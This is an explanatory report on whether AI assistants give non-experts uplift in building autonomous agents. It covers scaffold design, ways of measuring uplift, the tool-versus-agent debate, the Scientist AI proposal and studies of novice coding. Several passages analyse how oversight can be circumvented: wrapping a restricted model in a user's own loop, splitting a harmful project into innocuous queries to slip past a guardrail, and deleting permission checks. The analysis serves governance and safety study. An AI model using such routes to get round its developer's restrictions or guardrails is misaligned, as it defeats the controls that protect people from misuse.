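# How far AI assistants can help a non-expert design autonomous agents

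## What does building an autonomous agent involve, and what counts as uplift?

An autonomous agent is a language model that runs inside a program that lets it act, see the result and act again until it reaches a goal. The model only produces text, and the program, called a scaffold (or a harness in many papers from 2026), turns some of that text into actions such as searching a calendar, editing a file or sending a message. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) sums this up as agent = model + harness.

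Scaffolds matter for AI governance because people outside the company that trained a model can build them. Many policy proposals sort models by the amount of computation used to train them. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, points out that a scaffold can make a released model more capable without changing that amount. Building a scaffold has so far required some programming skill. An AI assistant, which a person consults by asking questions, might supply that skill to a non-expert, someone with no professional training in programming or machine learning. Researchers call the resulting gain uplift. Its size depends on what the person is trying to build, what kind of help the assistant gives and what the person could have done without it.

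### How text becomes action

Someone who uses a plain question-and-answer system for a task with several stages has to prompt it again at each stage. A scaffold automates that work. Take an agent that finds and books a meeting room. It needs two tools, which are ordinary functions that the program can run: `find_rooms`, which searches the office calendar, and `book_room`, which makes a reservation. The whole agent fits in a dozen lines of pseudocode:

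```
goal = "Book a room for 6 people, Tuesday 14:00 to 15:00"
history = [instructions, tool_descriptions, goal]
repeat at most 15 times:                         # stopping rule
    reply = model(history)                       # the model returns text
    if reply is a final message:
        return reply, calendar_shows_booking()   # independent check
    try:
        result = run(reply.tool, reply.details)  # find_rooms or book_room
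    if that fails:
        result = the error message               # error handling
    add reply and result to history              # memory
return "Stopped after 15 steps without finishing"
```

On the first pass, the model receives its instructions, a description of the two tools and the goal. It returns a short piece of structured text requesting `find_rooms` for Tuesday at 14:00 with six seats. The program runs the search and adds the answer, say Room 2 and Room 5, to the history. On the second pass, the model reads the longer history and requests a booking for Room 5. Suppose a colleague has taken Room 5 in the meantime. The calendar returns an error, the program adds it to the history, and the model requests Room 2 on the third pass. Once the calendar confirms the booking, the model writes a final message and the loop ends. Throughout, the model only writes requests, and the program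 carries them out.

Commercial agents run on the same cycle. OpenAI's Codex, for example, is a coding agent, meaning that it writes, runs and corrects code itself. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex queries the model, executes any tool call the model returns, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. It repeats this until the model stops requesting tools and produces a message for the user.

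The model has no memory between calls, so the program has to send the history again each time, and the history keeps growing. Every model also has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call. When the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction. The scaffold documented in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks for overflow after every tool result.

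*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) identifies four parts that a scaffold needs, and supports the claim by removing them one at a time. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot perceive or change anything outside its own text. Without context management, observations pile up until useful information is lost among them. Without control mechanisms, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it claims to have done. In the meeting-room example, the agent could report a booking that does not exist, which is why the pseudocode checks the calendar before it returns.

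An instruction such as "never book more than one room" is only text for the model to read, and the model may fail to follow it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes such guidance from an enforced rule, which needs code outside the model's discretion. To make the limit hold, a builder must make `book_room` reject a second request.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from December 2024, divides programs that call a model into workflows, in which code fixes the order of steps in advance, and agents, in which the model directs the process. A fixed script that searches for rooms and books the first one would be a workflow, and for simple requests it would be cheaper and more predictable than an agent. An agent becomes worthwhile when nobody can predict how many steps the job will take.

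### What the builder has to do

The builder first needs access to a model, usually through an account with a provider whose service accepts requests from other programs. The builder then defines the tools, each of which needs working code and a description, written for the model, of what the tool does and what details it requires. Next, the builder writes the loop that runs the agent. The builder then tests the agent on many requests, preferably against a dummy calendar, finds where it fails, revises the prompt, tools or code, and tests again.

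The loop is probably the easiest part. According to Anthropic's guide, many agent patterns take only a few lines of code. Tools need more thought. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, they spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The model made mistakes with relative file paths after the agent left its starting directory, so the engineers changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped. A meeting-room agent could similarly misread a date written as 03/04, and requiring an unambiguous date format could fix that.

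Finding such faults is harder than fixing them. *AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a debugging tool for agents, attributes the difficulty to the randomness of language models and the complexity of an agent's interaction with its environment. The same request may succeed one day and fail the next with no change in the code. A failed booking could come from a vague tool description, a bug in the loop, a calendar that returns confusing errors or a model that is not good enough, and the builder has to work out which.

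Some bugs make an agent more expensive to run without making it fail. Because the program sends the whole history on every pass, the total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Providers limit the added expense by caching, which reuses earlier computation as long as the new prompt begins with exactly the old one. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, so the prompts no longer matched and the saving was lost. The agent would still have given correct answers, so a novice with the same bug might notice only a higher bill.

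No-code platforms let people build agents without programming, but users still have to diagnose failures. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) describes agents on these platforms that get stuck in endless loops or call tools wrongly, and users who lack the technical knowledge to see why. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) cites earlier research in which non-experts prompted models opportunistically and struggled to form a stable picture of how the models work. If this is right, an assistant that only supplies code would help with a part of the job that already took little time. Help with testing and diagnosis could be more valuable, though these sources don't measure how much an assistant reduces the difficulty they describe.

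### Why a working scaffold does not make a competent agent

An agent can run without a software error and still book the wrong room. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the assembly of software around a model "necessary but not sufficient" for a competent agent, since the model itself must also be capable. They attribute much of current agents' ability to training by AI companies, particularly reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, which improves planning and tool use. Software engineering has benefited most because programs can test code automatically. Progress has been slower in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can judge the output.

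Longer tasks are also harder because early errors compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, steps are independent and no error can be repaired. It would complete a four-step booking about 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and a twenty-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Real agents often do better because the loop shows them their errors and gives them a chance to recover, though a scaffold can't supply the ability to recover if the model lacks it.

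Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the software. In *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of the field, they argue that the bottleneck is partly the reliability of the scaffold, the system that connects a model's outputs to long sequences of actions. The two views are compatible, since a good model can fail because of a poor scaffold, and no scaffold can supply a skill that the model lacks altogether.

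One successful demonstration is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, since an agent that works 60% of the time will pass a single trial more often than not. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials, and a fair test of a home-made agent should measure both. A study of how much an assistant helps people build agents also has to use the same model inside every agent. Otherwise a non-expert with a better model may produce a better agent, and the study will wrongly attribute the improvement to the assistant's design help.

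### Three tasks and three forms of help

"Designing an agent" covers three kinds of work that differ greatly in difficulty. Assembling a known design means reproducing a published scaffold, as anyone could do with the pseudocode above. Improving a design means changing an existing scaffold so that it scores higher on some measure, such as the share of fifty test requests that end in the right booking. The builder should confirm the gain on held-out tasks, which were not used to develop or select the design, because a scaffold can get better at its test requests without getting better at others. Inventing a design means producing a new kind of agent with no published example to follow.

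*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent template as a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a language model or tool that takes in text and returns text, and each connection carries one node's output to the next. In these terms, the assembler fills in a known graph, the improver adjusts a working graph's prompts, tools or connections, and the inventor designs a graph with new roles and connections.

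Liu and colleagues also observe that practitioners rarely search the full range of possible designs and rely instead on "folk intuition, manual design, or even opportunistic chance". They often lack the data for a proper search. A non-expert has no folk intuition to rely on and may also lack a measure, without which improvement in the sense used here cannot begin.

The line between improving a design and inventing one is blurry. One system in the survey, the Modular Agentic Planner, has six modules inspired by functions of the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning. The idea is old in neuroscience, but the arrangement was new for a language agent. It seems reasonable to count a new arrangement as an invention even if its inspiration came from another field, since few designs in any field would pass a stricter test.

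An assistant can help in three ways. It may only explain, so the user writes the program, runs it and works out what went wrong. It may write code on request, while the user runs the code and reports the errors. Or it may be a coding agent that builds and tests the agent for the user. The programmer Willison (2025) notes in *Designing agentic loops* that coding agents can run the code they write, correct its errors and experiment until they find a solution. But he considers setting up such loops a critical new skill, which begins with reducing the problem to a clear goal. The tasks and forms of help give nine combinations, shown here for the meeting-room agent.

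| | Explaining | Writing code on request | Building and testing outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assembling a known design** | Describes the loop and the two tools; the user programs them | Supplies the program; the user runs it and reports errors | Writes, runs and corrects the program on a dummy calendar |
| **Improving a design against a measure** | Suggests causes for the failures that the user describes | Writes test requests and revised tools; the user compares scores | Runs the tests, changes the scaffold and keeps what scores higher |
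| **Inventing a new kind of design** | Discusses ideas that no published agent has used | Writes a prototype of the user's idea | Proposes, builds and tests designs with no published model |

Evidence about one cell does not apply to the cells next to it. A coding agent may improve an existing scaffold's score without being able to teach a beginner to write a scaffold, and an assistant may explain the agent loop clearly without being able to invent a new design.

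### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of success. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system at once, so researchers compare groups. Let *p*₁ be the success rate of people with the assistant and *p*₀ the success rate of similar people at the baseline, which is usually the same task with internet search but no AI assistant. Uplift can be expressed as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or as a ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend the ratio for studies of harmful capabilities in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*.

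The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. The figures below come from an invented example in which 100 non-experts attempt each task at baseline and another 100 attempt it with an assistant.

| Task (invented figures) | Baseline | With assistant | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the meeting-room agent | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2 |
| Raise its score above a set mark | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 6 |

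The assistant helps four times as much with assembling as with improving when uplift is measured by the difference, but three times as much with improving when it is measured by the ratio. The difference counts the additional people who succeed, which matters if the concern is how many agents of a certain kind will exist. The ratio better shows a change in what is possible for people who almost always failed before.

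Ratios are unstable when the baseline is small. One more success in the second baseline group would cut the ratio from 6 to 4 but would barely change the difference. If nobody succeeds at baseline, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a novel capability that calls for the closest scrutiny. But even with no successes in 100, the true baseline rate could still be as high as about 3%. A large baseline limits how high the ratio can go. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect, but a success rate above 20% cannot rise fivefold. A test with that cut-off would therefore never flag a task at which a quarter of non-experts already succeed.

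Published studies have used both measures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Some tested differences in means, and others reported ratios, including 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. If that ratio described success rates, it could mean a rise from 10% to 25% or from 38% to 96%, so a reader would also need the baseline.

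*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading organisations define "uplift" in contradictory ways. The research organisation RAND includes any increase in human performance from AI access, whereas OpenAI has used the term for changes between versions of a model. The paper prefers "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. That objection is fair, since an assistant that confidently recommends a broken design could leave a beginner worse off than a good tutorial would, making the effect negative.

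Measured uplift also depends on the choice of baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues want the unaided group to have search engines, documentation and the other tools people normally use, so that the study does not understate what they can do alone. This sets a high baseline for agent building, because the web offers guides and sample code for the common designs. It is harder to decide whether platforms for building agents without code should count as ordinary tools. If they do, the baseline for assembling an agent rises and the measured uplift shrinks, even though the assistant is no worse. It is also difficult to keep the control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI and that control participants may use commercial assistants outside the test.

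Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the AI system works alone. This condition matters a good deal for coding agents but little for assistants that only explain. If a coding agent can build an equally good agent alone as it can with a person, the person has merely relayed a request. This is still uplift, because someone who could not build an agent now has one, but almost none of it comes from the user's own skill.

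## Can a user turn a system that only answers questions into an agent?

Yes, and the simplest way takes very little skill. The user writes a short program that repeatedly queries the system for the next action and carries it out. More than a decade before language models made this practical, writers on AI risk debated whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with at least human ability in most domains, would be safer if it only gave advice. The answer depended partly on how easily someone could turn such a system into an agent.

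### The debate over tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for systems that advise rather than act in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of AGI. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can follow or ignore, or change by adjusting the settings. He called such a system a tool. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have, but the tool only displays that action, whereas the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this.

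Writers on AI risk already called a system that only answers questions an "oracle". Karnofsky objected that they usually imagined an oracle as having its own goals and needing to be confined. His tool would have no goals and therefore no reason to deceive anyone. This difference matters a good deal for safety but much less for whether a user can turn the system into an agent, because a person acts on the output of either system, and a program can take that person's place.

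The programmer Jaan Tallinn had made this point a year earlier, in the exchange published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Karnofsky had sketched his tool in a few lines of code. Adapted to the meeting-room example, the sketch looks like this:

```
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score[action] = how_well(outcome, goal)
best = action with the highest score
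report(best)            # a tool stops here
# execute(best)         # an agent does this instead
```

Replacing `report` with `execute` makes the program act once. Running the program in a loop and adding each result to the data makes it an agent. Tallinn called the outer loop a "master" program and considered it trivial to write. Karnofsky, when asked whether he agreed, answered "Probably though not definitely." He wrote that a program able only to send data over the internet wouldn't necessarily accomplish as much as a well-funded person could, but he thought the arguments that it would find a way to overpower people were probably correct. He considered a greedy or malicious user the greater danger, since such a user could simply follow the tool's advice.

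Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that "just make suggestions" sounds safe only when stated in English. The system in the sketch above checks every possible action, but one that plans in the real world can't. It needs shortcuts for finding plans, a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants and a way to explain its choice. Each of these can go wrong in an adviser much as in an agent. Explanation is especially difficult because the reason for a chess computer's move, for example, is a search through billions of positions, which no person can check. Stuart Armstrong made the same point in *Tools versus agents* (2012). The best plan for a large goal might be a long sequence of computer commands, and the user would then have to judge it by the system's own summary.

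These objections weaken the main safety advantage of a tool, that a person reviews each answer before anything happens, but they don't show that a tool and an agent are the same. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky himself rejected the slogan that a sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, and he allowed that the two might differ somewhat in safety.

People may turn a tool into an agent even if the tool is safer. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without asking for approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) develops the economic side of this argument. If a person's review takes half the time of each decision, making the AI infinitely fast would only double the speed of the whole process, and any further gain would have to come from removing the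 person. Accuracy can also be a reason to remove the person. Gwern reports that in chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans at first improved on the computer's choices, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult. It can also decline to act and behave as a tool would, so with enough experience it should never do worse than one. Much of this argument concerns how developers train a system. A user who puts a finished model in a loop doesn't retrain it, and gets only the part of the benefit that comes from looking things up and seeing results. The economic argument applies more fully, since the user no longer has to carry out every answer by hand, but it doesn't show how hard it is to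 convert the system.

Replying to Gwern in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, Steven Byrnes argued that restricting AGI to oracles would make it easier for society to agree on limits. A rogue employee could delete the code that makes an agent ask permission before it acts. Turning an oracle into an unrestricted agent would take more work, and Byrnes thought this difficulty might have some value. He conceded that the barrier was "probably not that high" and would depend on how developers built the oracle and controlled access to it. He also wanted a rule, which outside auditors could check, that an AGI may do nothing except put pixels on a screen. In 2022, he added a note that the post has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

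The rule would be hard to apply to language models, because a model only produces text, even inside an agent. An auditor who examined only the model would find that it complied, even while a program on another computer was reading its answers and acting on them. To be useful, the rule would have to cover the connection between the model and other software. Byrnes assumed something close to this, since he pictured an oracle with no internet connection. A commercial model that other programs can query over the internet has almost none of that isolation.

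### Asking for a design and looping the answers

A user can get an agent from a system that only answers questions by two routes, which require different skills. On the design route, the user asks the system how to build an agent and then builds it. Byrnes suggested asking an oracle AGI how to design a safe agent. Armstrong warned that a tool asked for the best way to reach some goal might recommend creating an agent to pursue it. On the query-loop route, a program repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do next, takes that action and reports the result, so the user doesn't need to ask for a design.

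Building the query loop takes little design skill because the same outer program works for almost any goal. In the meeting-room example, the user doesn't have to plan for a room being taken, because the system can recommend another in its next answer. The system does the planning, but the user still has to connect the program to the calendar and decide when it should stop.

For the same reason, the result depends heavily on the quality of the answers. A person can discard a poor suggestion, but a simple loop carries it out and passes the consequences to the next query. Under the same simple assumptions as before, raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99% would raise the success rate on a twenty-step task from about 36% to about 82%, with no change to the user's program. A better model can therefore turn a useless home-made agent into a fairly good one even if its owner has learned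 nothing about design.

On the design route, poor advice leads to mistakes while the user is building the agent. The user may notice that the program doesn't run, but will find it harder to notice a missing check or a badly described tool. Once finished, however, the agent no longer depends on the adviser, and the user can run it on another model, including one that the adviser's developer doesn't control. A query loop has to query the system at every step, so whoever operates the system can monitor the requests and block them. A safeguard that works against a loop may therefore have no effect on an agent already built from the system's advice.

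A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described writing scripts that answered a question and, once they answered reliably, giving them the power to act with as little human input as possible. He called this "a natural progression", but it took him long experience and many errors to learn how to do it without the agents making a mess, and they still surprised him. This is one person's account of ordinary scripts, though it fits what later happened with language models, where granting the power to act was easy but knowing when the answers were good enough to act on took expertise.

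### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed recent case for an AI that only answers questions. It proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the available data and weighs them by how well they fit and how simple they are. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true. It keeps no memory from one query to the next, so the same query always gives the same result.

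Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of three properties: intelligence, the ability to act in the world (which they call affordances) and goal-directedness. They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. The Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only return probabilities.

The Scientist AI proposal concedes that a user could add the properties of an agent that the system lacks. Someone could, on purpose or by accident, repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal and use an outside program, called a scaffold, to carry out the answers. If the program included new observations in each query, the combined system would become increasingly aware of its situation. The program would supply the goal, the memory and the ability to act, while the Scientist AI supplied the intelligence. The Scientist AI's lack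 of memory offers little protection, because the program can resend the whole history with each query, as ordinary scaffolds do for language models.

Restricting the system to probabilities is a slightly better obstacle. A program that receives only probabilities has to propose the actions itself, as in Karnofsky's sketch. This is easy in the meeting room example, where the program can list every free room and query the system to find which booking is most likely to succeed. For an open-ended goal, there are too many possible actions to list. But Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to generate answers in proportion to their probability and to help design experiments, so a user might get candidate actions from the system itself.

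The main technical safeguard in the Scientist AI proposal is a guardrail made from the Scientist AI itself. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail estimates the probability that the question or the answer will lead to harm, and it blocks the answer if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. Under the proposal, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, and it would use additional computation during use to strengthen it against attacks. Outside the system, the proposal calls for access security measures, legislation, regulation, legal incentives and international treaties. According to the proposal, technical solutions alone can't remove the risk of misuse.

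The guardrail would probably stop the crudest misuse, such as a request for the next step in building a weapon. It would be less likely to catch a harmful project that a program has split into ordinary questions, because the user decides how much context each question contains. Small risks can also add up. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer with more than a 1% chance of causing harm, and an agent takes 200 steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance. Every answer would pass, yet the chance of at least one harmful result would be about 63%. The guardrail could do better if it estimated the long-term consequences of each step, as Bengio and colleagues intend, or if the operator kept a record of each user's queries. Someone would have to maintain and monitor that record outside the memoryless system.

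Other protections in the plan depend on who writes the questions. To stop the system from influencing the events it predicts, Bengio and colleagues would leave any mention of the AI out of the query, or pose the query on the assumption that the answer will have no effect on the world. A careful scientist could follow this practice, but a user who wants an agent would tell the system exactly what its last answer caused.

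The guardrail also does nothing if someone can run the system without it, so the proposal relies on access control for much the same reason that Byrnes's did. The paper is a research plan, so it argues for these safeguards but doesn't test them. If its arguments are right, the safeguards could make the query loop harder to use for serious harm, provided that the developer keeps control of the system. They would not prevent someone from making a harmless agent, such as a room-booking program, but perhaps they don't need to, since Bengio and colleagues are worried about catastrophe. The proposal also partly answers Yudkowsky and Armstrong, because it tries to define honest advice mathematically, which Karnofsky's sketch left to an unexplained prediction function.

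### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

In spring 2023, people began to do what Tallinn had described, using GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported on the two best-known programs, which ran GPT-4 in a continuous loop so that a user could state a goal and let the program work through a series of prompts. Such programs typically used LangChain, open-source software for linking prompts together, and Pinecone, a database that stored documents and earlier answers as the program's memory.

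Toran Bruce Richards, who uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, was the founder and lead developer of Significant Gravitas, a company that applies video-game techniques in other fields, so he was not a novice. BabyAGI is more relevant here because its author, Yohei Nakajima, was a partner at a venture capital firm. He told Kahn that he was primarily an investor, not a software developer, and that he was new to GitHub. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" that produced business ideas and marketing plans, and he tried to automate the whole process. He realized that the prototype would work better as a general agent for completing tasks only after he had posted about it and a friend had named it.

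Nakajima's case shows that someone who wasn't a professional software developer could write an influential agent program in 2023. It doesn't show how much AI helped him, since that would require knowing what he could have written without it. He also wasn't a typical non-expert, because he was already experimenting with the newest AI tools and could put together code that other people ran. Kahn attributes BabyAGI's popularity partly to its code, which was simpler than Auto-GPT's, and partly to its name.

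The first BabyAGI didn't carry out its own answers. In Karnofsky's terms it was still closer to a tool, though one that kept prompting itself. Within weeks, other developers, including a team from LangChain, made versions that acted on the internet. Their speed supports Tallinn's view that the step from advice to action is small. But because developers took that step, the episode is weaker evidence about whether Nakajima, or someone with less skill, could have taken it alone.

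There was much less evidence that the programs were useful than that people could make them. Users posted videos of BabyAGI looking for sales prospects, and others used Auto-GPT to research products or prepare for podcasts. Several people wrote, tested and debugged software with versions of the programs. People tend to post the runs that go well, so these examples can't show how often the programs failed. The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn it was not yet clear what such agents were suited to or how robust they would be on the wide range of tasks people would try.

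The risks were easier to see. Each pass through the loop sent paid requests to OpenAI, so a program that kept repeating the same steps could run up a large bill without finishing anything. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, considered accidental charges the most immediate risk. Kahn also warned that a careless instruction could lead an agent to buy something or make an appointment the user had not intended. A chatbot that misunderstands the same request produces a bad paragraph, which the user can ignore. A spending limit or an approval step for purchases takes only a few lines of code, but the builder has to think of it beforehand.

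### What changes when agents come ready-made

In 2023, someone who wanted GPT-4 to act had to write a loop or find one someone else had written. Companies now sell agents with the loop, tools and error handling built in, as OpenAI does with Codex, so a person with an ordinary task no longer needs the design route or the query loop. Gwern roughly predicted this on economic grounds, and Bengio and colleagues observe that the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on building agents that can do almost any task.

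It is therefore more useful now to ask whether an assistant helps a non-expert get an agent that the available products don't provide than whether they can get one at all. Such an agent might use an unusual set of tools or do a specialised job more reliably. A coding agent can also write the loop, connect the tools and run the tests itself, so a user can follow the design route without understanding the design.

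Conversion still matters where a developer has deliberately withheld the ability to act, as would be the case with the Scientist AI or a commercial agent that requires approval before it spends money. A user who dislikes the restriction can try to run the underlying model in his own loop. If the developer lets other programs query that model, the loop takes only a few lines of code. The restriction then depends on the model refusing or the developer noticing.

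## Do assistants give non-experts useful step-by-step help in building agents?

AI assistants probably do give non-experts useful step-by-step help in building known kinds of agents, but the evidence is indirect. No published trial appears to have had people without programming training build an agent, some with an AI assistant and others with only the web. The closest evidence comes from a randomized trial in which consultants did data science with GPT-4, and from records of how people use coding agents. Both suggest that AI helps novices a great deal to write code, but less to tell whether it is correct.

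### Studies of people building agents

Researchers who test tools for building agents mostly recruit people who already know the field. Participants in the user study for *AgentSPEX* (2026), which presents a language for specifying agents, generally had programming experience. Everyone who tried the workflow designer in *FlowForge* (2025) already knew about multi-agent workflows. *ChatDev 2.0* (2026) describes a no-code platform for building multi-agent systems but leaves studies of users with different levels of expertise to future work.

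The studies that did include laypeople are small. Four of the eight participants in the pilot for *A Low-Code Approach for the Automatic Personalization of Conversational Agents* (2026) had little or no programming experience. Each participant described two kinds of user, an elderly person and a person with paraplegia, and matched them to two versions of a chatbot, then filled in a questionnaire on how usable and useful they found the tool. All of them knew the study's supervisor, which may have made them generous, and nobody attempted the task without the tool. They were also adjusting a chatbot, which is a much smaller job than building an agent.

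*ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a proper comparison. Its system for lay users watches someone do a task in a web browser and turns the demonstration into a reusable workflow, with a small agent for each stage. Twelve people attempted three web tasks by demonstration, by prompting a single agent and by laying out the workflow by hand without AI help. Demonstration captured what people wanted, and how they wanted it done, better than either of the other methods. The result is tentative because only twelve people took part, and it comes from a product that already supplied the agents. Li and colleagues suggest that prompting is difficult partly because people often know how to do a routine web task but find it hard to describe.

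Some non-experts learn about agents in workshops. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes a half-day course for curators at the Gene Ontology Consortium, who maintain a shared description of what genes do. The organisers prepared the computing environment, model access and exercises in advance. Preliminary feedback suggested that the curators gained access to agents and came to understand the concepts, but it doesn't show that any of them could build an agent on their own afterwards.

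Many non-experts also appear to be trying to build agents. Zapier, which sells software that connects apps, surveyed people who build things with AI and found that 37% of those without a formal programming background had made chatbots or assistants. Many of these may only answer questions. Surveying builders also leaves out people who gave up, so the results can't provide a success rate.

### A randomized trial with consultants

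The best controlled evidence concerns data science, which, like agent building, requires both writing code and judging whether a model works. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports an experiment from spring 2024 that randomly assigned Boston Consulting Group staff to work with or without GPT-4. The GPT-4 group received a short training in prompting ChatGPT, and the other group received a training of similar length in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. More than 60% of participants had never coded or knew only the basics. Each person attempted two of three 90-minute tasks, and 487 people completed the experiment.

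In the coding task, participants had to clean two datasets in Python and answer questions about them. The statistics task included checking an AI's recommendations and finding out why a model performed badly. In the prediction task, participants built a model of football results and assessed whether it was reliable enough to guide investments. Wiles and colleagues designed all three so that ChatGPT would answer wrongly if someone simply gave it the question. The table shows how far each group was from the benchmark set by 44 of the firm's data scientists, who worked without AI.

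| Task | Web resources only | With GPT-4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points below | 14 points below | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 points below | 12 points below | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 points below | 26 points below | 17 |

The gain was largest on the task that mostly involved writing code. The order of the gains is consistent with an assistant supplying code more easily than judgement, though the prediction row isn't strictly comparable with the others because Wiles and colleagues scored that task by a different method. On the coding and statistics tasks, people with the least coding experience gained the most.

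The coding score measures the share of steps that were correct, so a partly correct answer still earns credit. Among people who submitted the coding task, five of the 167 with GPT-4 got everything right and none of the 133 without it did, a gain of only three percentage points. If GPT-4 had made no difference to perfect scores, there would still have been about a 5% chance of all five falling in the GPT-4 group. A single wrong step can make an agent fail, so a novice who gets most of the program right may still have nothing that runs. But someone building an agent can usually run it and try again, and may have far longer than 90 minutes.

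After the tasks, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT. The people who had used it did no better than the control group, so they had apparently learned little they could use without it. They were also worse at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, a judgement agent builders need when deciding which jobs to trust to a model. GPT-4 is now old, and current coding agents do much more of the work themselves, so the trial probably understates how much working code a novice can get today. There is less reason to think that novices' judgement has improved.

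A much larger trial took place in August 2026. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), registered by researchers at Stanford University, covers 6,806 employees of an IT services company based in India. Of these, 2,556 were "non-coders", who worked in departments such as sales and marketing and typically had no formal coding skills. The non-coders received either a weaker or a stronger set of Claude models through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and had to add features to an application whose code had never appeared online. The registration contains no results.

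None of the non-coders worked without AI, because the researchers thought this would be unfair and demotivating. Instead, they assumed that non-coders would score zero without it. That is probably close to the truth for these tasks, but it would be a poor assumption for agent building, where sample code and no-code platforms let some people succeed without AI. The study also includes runs in which the models attempt every task alone, which will help separate the person's contribution from the AI's. The researchers predict that AI will help people more if they know more about coding, which is the opposite of what Wiles and colleagues found on coding and statistics.

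Other research on AI and programming leaves non-programmers out or lacks a control group. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) classifies participants as experienced, students or mixed, with no category for non-programmers. In *Generative AI in Computer Science Education* (2025), 86 adults learned Python with ChatGPT's help, and those with no programming experience scored lower on early assessments than the rest. Access to ChatGPT therefore didn't immediately remove the advantage of prior experience. Because all the participants had ChatGPT, the study can't measure how much it helped them.

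### What non-programmers manage by prompting

Since early 2025, people have used the term "vibe coding" for describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found that 78% of the relevant sources addressed novices or non-programmers, but it recorded only each source's audience and did not compare these groups with experts. *Vibe coding* (2025) concluded from videos of people at work that programming and AI expertise was essential to success. But everyone in the videos was an experienced coder, so the study couldn't show how people without such expertise would fare. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) also describes it as unclear whether the benefits and failures found among developers extend to people without formal training in programming.

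The largest body of data comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent it studied. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with that agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model rated how much the user in each transcript seemed to know about the task and judged whether they got what they wanted. A session counted as a verified success only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

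Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for other users. Occupation made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

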